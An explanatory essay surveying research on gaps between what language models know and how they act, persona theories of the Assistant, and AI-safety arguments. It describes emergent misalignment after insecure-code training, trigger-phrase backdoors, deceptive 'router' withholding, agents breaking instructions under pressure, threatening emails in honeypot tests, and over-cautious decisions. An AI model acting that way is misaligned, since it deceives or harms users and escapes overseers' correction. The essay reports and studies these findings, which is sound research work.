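Here q(s) is the probability of state s according to the probes, g is the value of a state, and sₐ is the state that action a leads to from s. In an example that Okcu and colleagues constructed, an agent that could be in any of nine positions moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47. Moving up has an expected value of 3.95, so the gap is 1.48. If the agent could first learn its exact position, its expected value would be 5.34. That is 1.39 more than moving up, but the gap excludes this difference because it is due to uncertainty, and no single move could have gained it under that belief.

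Many tests of agents don't make this separation. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) points out that researchers often compare an agent running a simulated business with a reference player that can see hidden facts. The agent's shortfall then combines what it didn't know with what it knew but failed to act on.

The average gap fell from 0.467 when Okcu and colleagues made the model move without reasoning to 0.268 when it reasoned first. Errors in the probes can't explain the drop, since the gap shrank about as much on the moves where the probes decoded the whole state correctly.

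The probes found a less precise picture of the maze after the model reasoned, although we might expect reasoning to make it clearer. In states outside their training data, the probes identified the exact position 35 percent of the time before reasoning and 13 percent afterwards. By the end of its reasoning, the model's activity may reflect the chosen move more than the maze.

The inferred values are the weakest part of this measurement. In new states, they predicted only 29 percent of the moves made without reasoning and 45 percent of the moves made after reasoning, while random guessing among four moves would get 25 percent right. Some of the apparent gap may be error in the inferred values. A gap of zero also doesn't mean that a move is good, because an agent that preferred to stand in a corner and stood there would have no gap.

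In a further test, on a related maze with four rooms, the researchers used the same internal activity but fitted the values to the planner's moves, which were the best ones, instead of the model's. Accuracy on test data rose from 45 to 96 percent. The fitting itself may account for part of that rise, since a method that can read the agent's position can learn which way to go from there. But it had to get that position from the model's activity, so a lack of information about the position doesn't explain the model's bad moves.

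### Into the wall

In three of the recorded failures, the agent tried to walk into a wall. Okcu and colleagues showed the model the same grid and asked whether the way was blocked, and it correctly said yes each time. The model could therefore read the wall from the grid, though a separate question may bring out information that it didn't use when it moved. Three examples chosen from a set of failures can't show how common this is.

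The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average and usually settled about halfway through the reasoning. The researchers compared the model's answers to six factual questions about the maze before and after 682 of these changes, and an answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right only 14 times. In 66 of the 161 switches from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

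Adding one sentence to the model's unfinished reasoning was usually enough to change its choice. The researchers wrote the sentence as if the model had looked at the grid again and found that its second choice was the correct move. This changed the choice every time when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70 percent, and 62.5 percent of the time when that probability was above 95 percent. A neutral sentence changed the choice in fewer than 10 percent of cases.

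The grid was still in the prompt, so the model could check the inserted line against it. But a sentence that reports a second look usually follows a real one, and the model responds as though this one did too. Similarly, a conditioning model in the bandit treats its own pull as evidence.

Changing the model's internal activity had much less effect. Pushing the activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6 percent of the time, no more often than a random push of the same size. Information that a probe can read from a model may therefore have little influence on the move it chooses, although Okcu and colleagues tried only a few kinds of edit. Their results also come from one small model, mostly in one maze.

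### The right calculation and the wrong button

Researchers had already called this kind of failure in games the *knowing-doing gap*. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured it in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, using a bandit with coloured buttons for arms. They told the 27-billion-parameter version to follow a standard rule called upper confidence bound (UCB). Under this rule, the player scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for rarely tried buttons, then presses the one with the highest score.

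The model had to write out the rule, calculate the scores and press a button. Its calculations identified the right button 87 percent of the time. When they did, it pressed that button only 21 percent of the time. In 58 percent of these cases, it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried, typically after working out that it should try a new one.

The smallest version, with 2 billion parameters, also tended to repeat whatever it had done most often. When the history contained many presses of one button, it pressed that button 96 percent of the time, even if the reward was low. The largest version did so 14 percent of the time. Schmied and colleagues compare this with the copycat problem in driving networks and suspect it comes from training on prediction. In most text, something that has come up many times is likely to come up again.

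After reinforcement learning on their own reasoning, a form of on-policy training, the two smaller versions both earned more reward. The smallest model tried more of the buttons. After short runs of repetition, it chose the most frequent button 35 percent of the time, down from 70, but after long runs it still repeated itself often.

Whether the training narrowed the knowing-doing gap is less clear, because the figures for that gap come from the largest model, which didn't receive the training. *PaperGuide* (2026) ran a similar test on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, before and after training it to read scientific papers. When the model's reasoning was right, it chose the right arm 42 percent of the time before training and 50 percent afterwards. This is weak evidence, because the model's reasoning was right on only about one step in seven.

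Two simpler changes also worked well. When Schmied and colleagues had the largest model try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as UCB. The smallest model did about as well as UCB after they trained it to imitate 32,000 games that UCB had played. Imitation had a good chance of working here because UCB bases its choices only on past presses and rewards, so the recordings contained everything the model needed.

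*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that the knowing-doing gap also arises because models struggle to choose at random with the right probabilities, even when they know them. This difficulty could matter in poker, where a good player sometimes bluffs. It doesn't explain the result with Gemma, because UCB requires no randomness.

### Where the reasoning stops counting

Part of a reported gap can come from how researchers read a model's reasoning. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested poker agents. When software guessed an agent's decision from phrases such as "should raise", the guess conflicted with the agent's action 22 to 26 percent of the time. When the agent wrote its decision on a labelled line, the conflict rate fell to 0.7 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4 percent for DeepSeek-Reasoner. The reasoning often mentioned several moves,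 and the software had picked the wrong one.

The real failures came earlier, between the reasoning and the decision. Wang had Haiku write down its chance of winning, the chance it needed to break even, the decision rule and its decision. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42 percent and the break-even point at 16.7 percent. Its rule was to raise if its chance of winning exceeded the break-even point by more than five percentage points, but it called. Its stated reason was that the hand was marginal.

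Haiku departed from its own stated rule in this way 218 times, and all but one were too cautious. Poor arithmetic would have produced errors in both directions. In a separate comparison, telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut such departures from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of decisions. DeepSeek-Reasoner made far fewer such departures.

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, a 2026 study of cancer treatment decisions, found a similar pattern. In 3.1 to 9.1 percent of items, a model's reasoning mentioned the correct next step but its final decision left it out. The most cautious models had the largest gaps, and they sometimes asked for more information instead of committing to a treatment. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, but only because it committed more readily, often to the wrong action. A model can also mention an option without recognising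 that it is right, so not all of these cases show knowledge that the model failed to use.

These failures differ from those of the library model without a timetable. Giving the maze agent a better map, or Haiku a better estimate of its chances, wouldn't fix a choice that doesn't depend on them. A model can have the information needed to predict the right act, and even include it in its written reasoning, without acting on it.

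### Characters in questionnaires and in games

The same question arises when a model plays a character. It may describe the character accurately and still not act as the character would.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 chat models personality questionnaires and then tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model decided how many cards to turn over when some carried a penalty. Only about a quarter of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those were in the direction expected from studies of people, about what chance would give.

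Telling a model to be agreeable made its questionnaire answers much more agreeable, but had little consistent effect on how often it changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. Larger models came closer to the way personality relates to behaviour in people, though only one, with 235 billion parameters, was clearly better than chance. That standard is debatable, since an AI's agreeableness needn't lead to the same behaviour as a person's.

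In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by comparing each model's behavior with its own predictions. They used the trust game, in which a player with 10 dollars decides how much to send to a partner. The amount triples, and the partner decides how much to return. Three open models played the game as people of different ages, education levels and personalities. The researchers also asked each model how such traits would affect the amount sent.

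For openness to experience, the predicted order matched the amounts sent in every comparison. For education, the correlation was negative every time, so the models tended to predict the reverse of what they did. These comparisons used only 50 characters, which makes results for individual traits unreliable. In multi-round games, the models' forecasts of their own payments mostly became less accurate the further ahead the forecast was.

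Putting a model's own predictions into its prompt raised the correlation between prediction and behaviour in two of the three models, from 0.5 to 0.8 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.4 to 1.0 for the 8B version. For Gemma 2 27B, the correlation fell from 0.4 to about zero. Part of the trouble for the Llama models may have been that a belief they could state when asked had little influence on their behaviour when they weren't asked to state it.

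### Replaying a story from the middle

In *ANIMASK* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared characters played by models with the original writers' versions. They stopped 40 stories and scripts partway through, wrote a detailed persona for each main character, and had six models from 2026 play the characters from that point on, with nothing directing the plot. During the replays, the researchers interviewed the characters about what they knew, their relationships and their values. Average scores for these answers were between 87 and 96 out of 100 and didn't decline as the story went on.

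The replays nevertheless went differently from the scripts. The authors had resolved the central conflict in 39 of the 40 scripts, while only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal. Most often, the characters in the replays kept their goals, avoided anything irreversible and waited. In one script, a secretary accepts an offer that would save her cousin, but in all six replays she neither accepts nor refuses it.

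An author steers events towards an ending, but nobody did this in the simulation, so the comparison probably exaggerates the models' caution. A second test doesn't have this weakness. For each of 3,846 decisions, the researchers removed the persona, kept the facts of the situation and had the model choose again. Another model rated how forceful each choice was, from giving way to using threats or deception.

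In about three quarters of decisions, the model without the persona already acted within the range the persona called for. The persona clearly changed the choice to fit the character in 7 to 18 percent of decisions, depending on the model. How accurately a character described its traits didn't predict how much its persona changed its choices. One character, Isolde Varne, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She said so in every interview and got full marks, but when her persona called for force, she backed down, as the model did without the persona.

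Characters usually acted in role, making choices within the persona's range 80 to 86 percent of the time. The shortfall was concentrated in cases where the persona called for crossing a line. A fifth of the actions in those cases were milder than the persona required, compared with about 3 percent when it called only for pressing on. A test can't show whether the character or the Assistant determined the choice if both would do the same thing.

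### Forecasting one answer and forecasting a habit

If models had good knowledge of their own behaviour, we could ask them where such gaps would appear. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, tested a very simple form of this knowledge. They showed a model a prompt and asked about the answer it would give, such as what the answer's second character would be or whether the answer would favour making money. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

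Before training, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 32.6 percent of the time, about as often as if it had always guessed the most common answer. After training on examples of its own behaviour, it was right 49.4 percent of the time on new kinds of prompt. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o predicted Llama's after training on the same examples, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. Llama therefore seems to have used information about itself that the examples didn't contain. But the models couldn't predict longer outputs such as stories.

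Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their habits instead of single answers, and found that these self-forecasts were mostly forecasts about AI in general. When models had only a description of a situation, the correlation between their forecasts and their behaviour was 0.04. When they saw the exact test questions, it was 0.24, but other models' forecasts about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.35. Models' estimates of their own harmful behaviour from a description were also 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for a typical AI agent.

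The two results are compatible. A model can work out a single short answer, and then a fact about it, while it processes the question. How often it gives in to users is a rate across hundreds of conversations, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of the model represents that rate. They also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some narrow forecasts but also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing their earlier versions.

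An agent's stated commitment to its instructions can be mostly accurate and still be of little use for predicting when the agent will break them. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents running on three models expressed strong commitment to their instructions in every run, then broke them under pressure in 2.9 to 6.2 percent of runs. Every agent gave nearly the same assurance, so the researchers couldn't use it to tell which agents would follow their instructions. They didn't test whether more specific questions, such as what the agent's policy requires in a particular case, would have predicted this better.

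## Who acts when the predicted character speaks

When the model playing Isolde Varne backed down, the choice looked like the Assistant's, not hers. But the Assistant is also a character whose lines the model predicts, and researchers disagree about what that implies. Some think the Assistant's traits explain nearly everything an AI assistant does. Others think that whatever performs the character may have different aims. A third group thinks the Assistant differs from other roles because a model can discover that the Assistant's description fits the model itself. These views lead to different expectations about how a model would behave in untested situations.

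### Training as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Under their persona selection model, training on a response to a message should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response. Narrow training can therefore change behaviour in unrelated areas.

Their main evidence is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained models on coding conversations in which the Assistant adds security flaws that nobody requested. In one, a user building a telehealth app supplies a program with a gap in it. The Assistant fills the gap with a line that loads patients' insurance details using a Python module whose documentation warns against using it on untrusted data. The Assistant doesn't mention the risk. After training on many such conversations, models sometimes expressed a wish to harm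 people or take over the world.

Suppose a model initially assigns a 97 percent probability to the Assistant being honest and competent, 2.5 percent to it being careless and 0.5 percent to it being malicious. Honest, competent programmers add a flaw like this to 1 percent of their answers, careless ones to 40 percent and malicious ones to 80 percent. After one flawed answer, the probability of malice is 17 percent. After three, it is 62 percent.

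If the user had asked for the flaw, all three kinds of programmer would have supplied it about equally often, so the answer would have revealed little about the programmer's character. *Inoculation prompting* applies this idea by changing the training prompts to request the bad behaviour. When researchers did this with the same insecure code, the models did not become broadly misaligned. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary of the theory, compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also describes a model that was trained on requested cheating in programming tests and did not learn to cheat.

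Wang and colleagues, whom Marks and colleagues cite, found a feature in GPT-4o's internal activity that strongly controls emergent misalignment. The same feature is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters, so the fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a kind of character the model could already represent.

### An explanation that fits too easily

A critic replying to the essay objected that the theory could also have explained the opposite result. Most people who write insecure code are poorly trained, not malicious, so a model that stayed friendly would also have seemed to confirm the theory. The arithmetic in the example above supports this objection. If careless programmers added such flaws as often as malicious ones, the probability of malice could never exceed 17 percent, however many flawed answers the model was trained on. Predicting emergent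 misalignment in advance would require knowing how often each kind of person writes such code.

Marks replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary mistakes. By his estimate, about a sixth of them include an unrequested command that gives every user full access to a file. He also pointed to models that learned to use outdated bird names and then answered as if it were the nineteenth century, saying, for example, that the United States has 38 states. The critic admitted that this result was harder to explain away.

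A result from Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, makes the objection more pressing. They trained two small open models on answers to questions about health, careers and cars. Answers written in the voice of an evil character made the models much more malicious. Answers that were merely wrong had almost no such effect, although Marks and colleagues use wrong medical answers to illustrate how malice becomes more likely. The wrong answers did lower the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. The theory can explain these results by supposing that the models learned to play an ignorant adviser, but that explanation also came after the results.

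Predictions made beforehand would be more convincing. If post-training only selects and refines a character, the base model should already contain the ingredients. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could read emotional content from base models' internal activity as accurately as from that of their instruction-tuned versions. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) applies the same idea to models with secret instructions, such as to love owls and show it in every response. Its finding, stated in the title, fits the theory. But a base model could recognise an intention in text without being the source of that intention in an Assistant.

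### Whether there is anything besides the character

Marks and colleagues doubt that their account is complete. They describe two extreme views. In one, the model is like an operating system, and all the goals belong to the characters it runs. In the other, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. In an intermediate view, a simple mechanism called a router chooses which character speaks.

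A router could deceive people without any character lying. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice as a liar, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be honest, but the system would still be withholding information it has. Su and colleagues showed that such switches are easy to train. They trained models on 500 examples with a trigger phrase and 500 without, and the models behaved maliciously when the phrase appeared and close to normally otherwise.

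Goal-directed behaviour in text where the Assistant isn't speaking would count against the simplest version of the theory, and Marks and colleagues found an example. They wrote a message in which a user promises to toss a coin, then give Claude a probability problem if it lands heads or make it help poison a city's water if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave both results about equal probability.

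A pure predictor has no reason to expect coin flips to favour the Assistant, so post-training changed more than how the Assistant's own lines sound. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or that the model has learned to tell stories that turn out as the Assistant would want. A shoggoth that had adopted the Assistant's preferences would also produce this result.

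Other odd behaviour is even harder to interpret. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its reasoning, said no in its answer and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a model trying and failing to play a consistent character. That may be right, but if every inhuman response counts as a failure to play the character, behaviour alone can't refute the theory.

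They also think the theory might become less accurate as the amount of reinforcement learning grows, since enough of it can teach goals from scratch. In the discussion of their essay, a contributor to the scenario *AI 2027* argued that such training would gradually distort the Assistant until it resembled no character in the pretraining text. The Assistant would still be in charge, but knowledge of human characters would be little help in predicting what it would do.

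### The actor who isn't drunk

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone, think a system can predict a person without becoming like that person, just as an actor can play a drunk convincingly while sober. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* explores this argument in a dialogue between two invented characters, a pessimist and an optimist.

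The pessimist says that to predict a conversation in a bar, you need to know what the drinkers know as well as what you already know, and being drunk yourself would only make that harder. Similarly, a system that predicts kind people needs an accurate model of kindness, but that model needn't control what the system chooses.

If this is right, good conduct in tests is weak evidence about other situations. A con man may repay a loan of five dollars because he hopes to borrow much more. The library's model may refuse to reveal what Mrs Hall has borrowed because refusing protects her privacy, or because refusing gets approval. The two motives produce the same transcripts until revealing her books would bring more approval than refusing.

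The optimist answers that people need the right behaviour, not the right inner state, so an actor who always stays in character would be good enough. Training can also determine behaviour beyond its examples. A small network trained on part of an addition table for clock arithmetic, where 10 + 5 makes 3, can learn a general method that gets the rest of the table right. The comparison with an actor also assumes a performer who had aims before taking the part. The optimist says a language model has no separate agent behind it that consults a model of a kind person.

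The pessimist replies that goodness, unlike arithmetic, has no single correct solution. In the dialogue's example, a game-playing agent was trained on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still went right. Moving the coin in a few percent of training levels fixed this, but someone had to know that the coin's position mattered. The pessimist says that with a very powerful system, people would need to know such things before the first failure.

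This is a strong argument. It applies whenever two aims fit the same training data, as with the "evening desk" header in the library's transcripts, so it doesn't depend on a hidden performer. But it also suggests an ordinary remedy, more varied training. Inoculation prompting and the results from training Claude on ethical reasons show that developers can influence which of several explanations a model learns.

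The pessimist also argues that if people reward answers that merely look good, training favours a system that works out what they will approve. The optimist points out that networks can learn to read handwritten digits even with twenty random labels for every correct one. That works only if the correct label is still more common than any particular wrong one. Users who thank the Assistant for confident guesses all err in the same direction, so the example isn't very reassuring.

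If a capable model kept behaving well when the stakes were high and it had good reason to think nobody would find out, that would count against the actor argument. This is hard to arrange because a model may recognise a test, and the pessimist doubts that there is always a safe way to check. Most of the available evidence concerns what appears when the performance slips. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", the standard goal of misaligned AIs in stories. Claude's preferences about coin tosses also matched the Assistant's. The first result looked like another familiar character and the second like the same one, rather than an alien performer. But a performer good enough to hide its aims would not show them in tests like these.

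Some critics accept that today's Assistant is like a person but still expect trouble. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that a system which learns and develops differently from people would not end up with the values people would reach, even if it started with a human-like character. The experiments with current models don't address this argument.

### A role that fits the model

*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* begins with an online debate. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that Claude realises the Assistant rather than role-playing it, meaning the Assistant really exists in the running system. Jack Lindsey, one of the creators of the persona selection model, asked whether a model that writes John F. Kennedy's lines also realises Kennedy. If it doesn't, something must make the Assistant different from Kennedy.

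According to the essay, the two roles differ in the evidence a model encounters while playing them. A model playing Kennedy can't sign a cheque or telephone his wife, and it can use all the common programming languages, so the evidence keeps undermining its description of itself as Kennedy. A model playing the Assistant encounters the users, Python tools and memory files that an AI assistant would expect, which keep supporting its self-description.

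Developers can choose some traits freely. For example, there was no fact about what Claude was called until Anthropic named it. But a model can also learn about itself from pretraining text about language models, from the results of its actions during reinforcement learning, and perhaps from its own internal states. The essay argues that these sources push the model towards an accurate self-description, whatever the developer writes.

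A related idea treats an action as a prediction that comes true because the model makes it. When the library's model predicts that its next word will be "eight", it writes "eight", which makes the prediction true. But predicting that the library closes at eight does not affect when it closes. A model that learned this difference would have learned part of what do(a) expresses, and might stop treating its own guesses as evidence about the timetable.

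To do that, a model would first have to recognise its own words. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then read their own and one another's answers. They measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its predictions over more possible next tokens. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference when it read the same texts.

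G. and Lindsey also gave Llama open requests, such as asking it to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. They ran each of eight requests 50 times, and the chat model chose from fewer topics than the base model on all eight. This complicates the comparison with twenty questions, where a chatbot has no object in mind until the end, although favouring certain answers isn't the same as having already picked one. When researchers wrote the opening words of an answer about haggis, the chat model was less certain how to continue if the user had asked for any food than if they had asked about haggis. It could also often report that someone else had started its answer.

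These results suggest that post-training gives a model some ability to tell its own text from other text, but they don't show that it uses this ability to correct self-delusion. Lower entropy means the model is more confident after reading its own words, which could just as easily make it more likely to build on a mistake.

The effect also isn't entirely specific to the Assistant character. When G. and Lindsey told all five models to speak as pirates, each still had its lowest entropy on its own pirate text. In one model, the effect appeared in the Assistant's turn after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. This is some evidence against the idea that a model identifies itself by acting and observing the results, though later training strengthened the effect and extended it to other text.

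In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) looked more directly for a difference between roles. Llama 3.1 70B wrote one-sentence news summaries in 22 roles, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. It then judged, in each role and as the Assistant, whether it had written each summary. In the most distinctive roles, the best predictor of its answer was usually how much less surprising the text was to that role than to the Assistant. G. also tried 22 other roles as the baseline in place of the Assistant. The Assistant was among the three best baselines for seven of the eight most distinctive roles.

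So the model seems to use the Assistant as a default against which it compares other characters. But these are correlations in one model, and the Assistant appears to recognise a style more than an author. It claimed to have written the librarian's summaries 89 percent of the time, about as often as it claimed its own, and it readily claimed the base model's summaries too.

The essay suggests a clearer test. Developers could tell a model that it is Kennedy, train it extensively on coding by reinforcement learning, and then check who it believes it is. If it still believed it was a president from the 1960s, that would be strong evidence against the self-model view. The essay predicts that this result would be hard to produce, but cites no attempt to produce it.

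Some earlier results count against a strong version of the view. When models predicted their own habits, they mostly described AI in general. Claudius, a model that ran a shop, stopped describing itself as human only after inventing another false story.

### Why a pure imitator might be safe

The actor argument would matter less if imitation kept a system within human limits. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. A system that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and training it to imitate people well pushes it away from such behaviour.

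Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion. One, which they attribute to Yudkowsky, is that a system able to predict human planning must contain a planner, which could decide to take over. They reply that a system can work out a plan without carrying it out. Suppose the system predicts how a manager would arrange to have computers built. It may calculate which emails would achieve this, but it sends only what the manager would have sent.

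Another argument supposes that a hidden agent inside the network imitates people during training so that it can survive and pursue its own goals later. Cohen and Hutter answer that throughout training, this agent's only useful act would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. A fixed "yes" would work as well, so training should gradually remove the agent or put its parameters to better use. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and depends on how the network is built, especially on whether the two parts share parameters.

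A third argument is that a model might treat its context as part of a story about an AI that takes over, and continue the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of their stories wouldn't contain a working plan. This reply is weaker for smaller harms such as threatening emails, which need no superhuman plan and which models have written in honeypot tests.

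The argument depends on high-quality imitation, including in situations the system creates by its own actions, and low error on recordings doesn't guarantee that. The library's perfect predictor often gives the wrong closing time, so users could soon tell it from the clerk. Such failures don't weaken the argument much, because a system that lacks information usually becomes less competent, not more powerful. Running many copies of an imitator might be a more serious problem, since no human demonstrator has ever had thousands of copies of themselves to work with.

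The argument would fail if a system trained only to predict people secretly pursued a long-term aim that no person in its data would pursue. Emergent misalignment comes closest, since training models to imitate insecure code led them to talk about world domination, which the code examples didn't mention. But people write about world domination too, and talking about it is different from achieving it. The models had also been through other kinds of training before they were trained on the code.

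Cohen and Hutter don't extend their conclusion to systems trained by reinforcement learning to plan over long periods, which they consider an extinction risk. They want regulators to treat those systems differently from systems trained to predict. Most current AI assistants combine both kinds of training, so the argument covers only part of their training.
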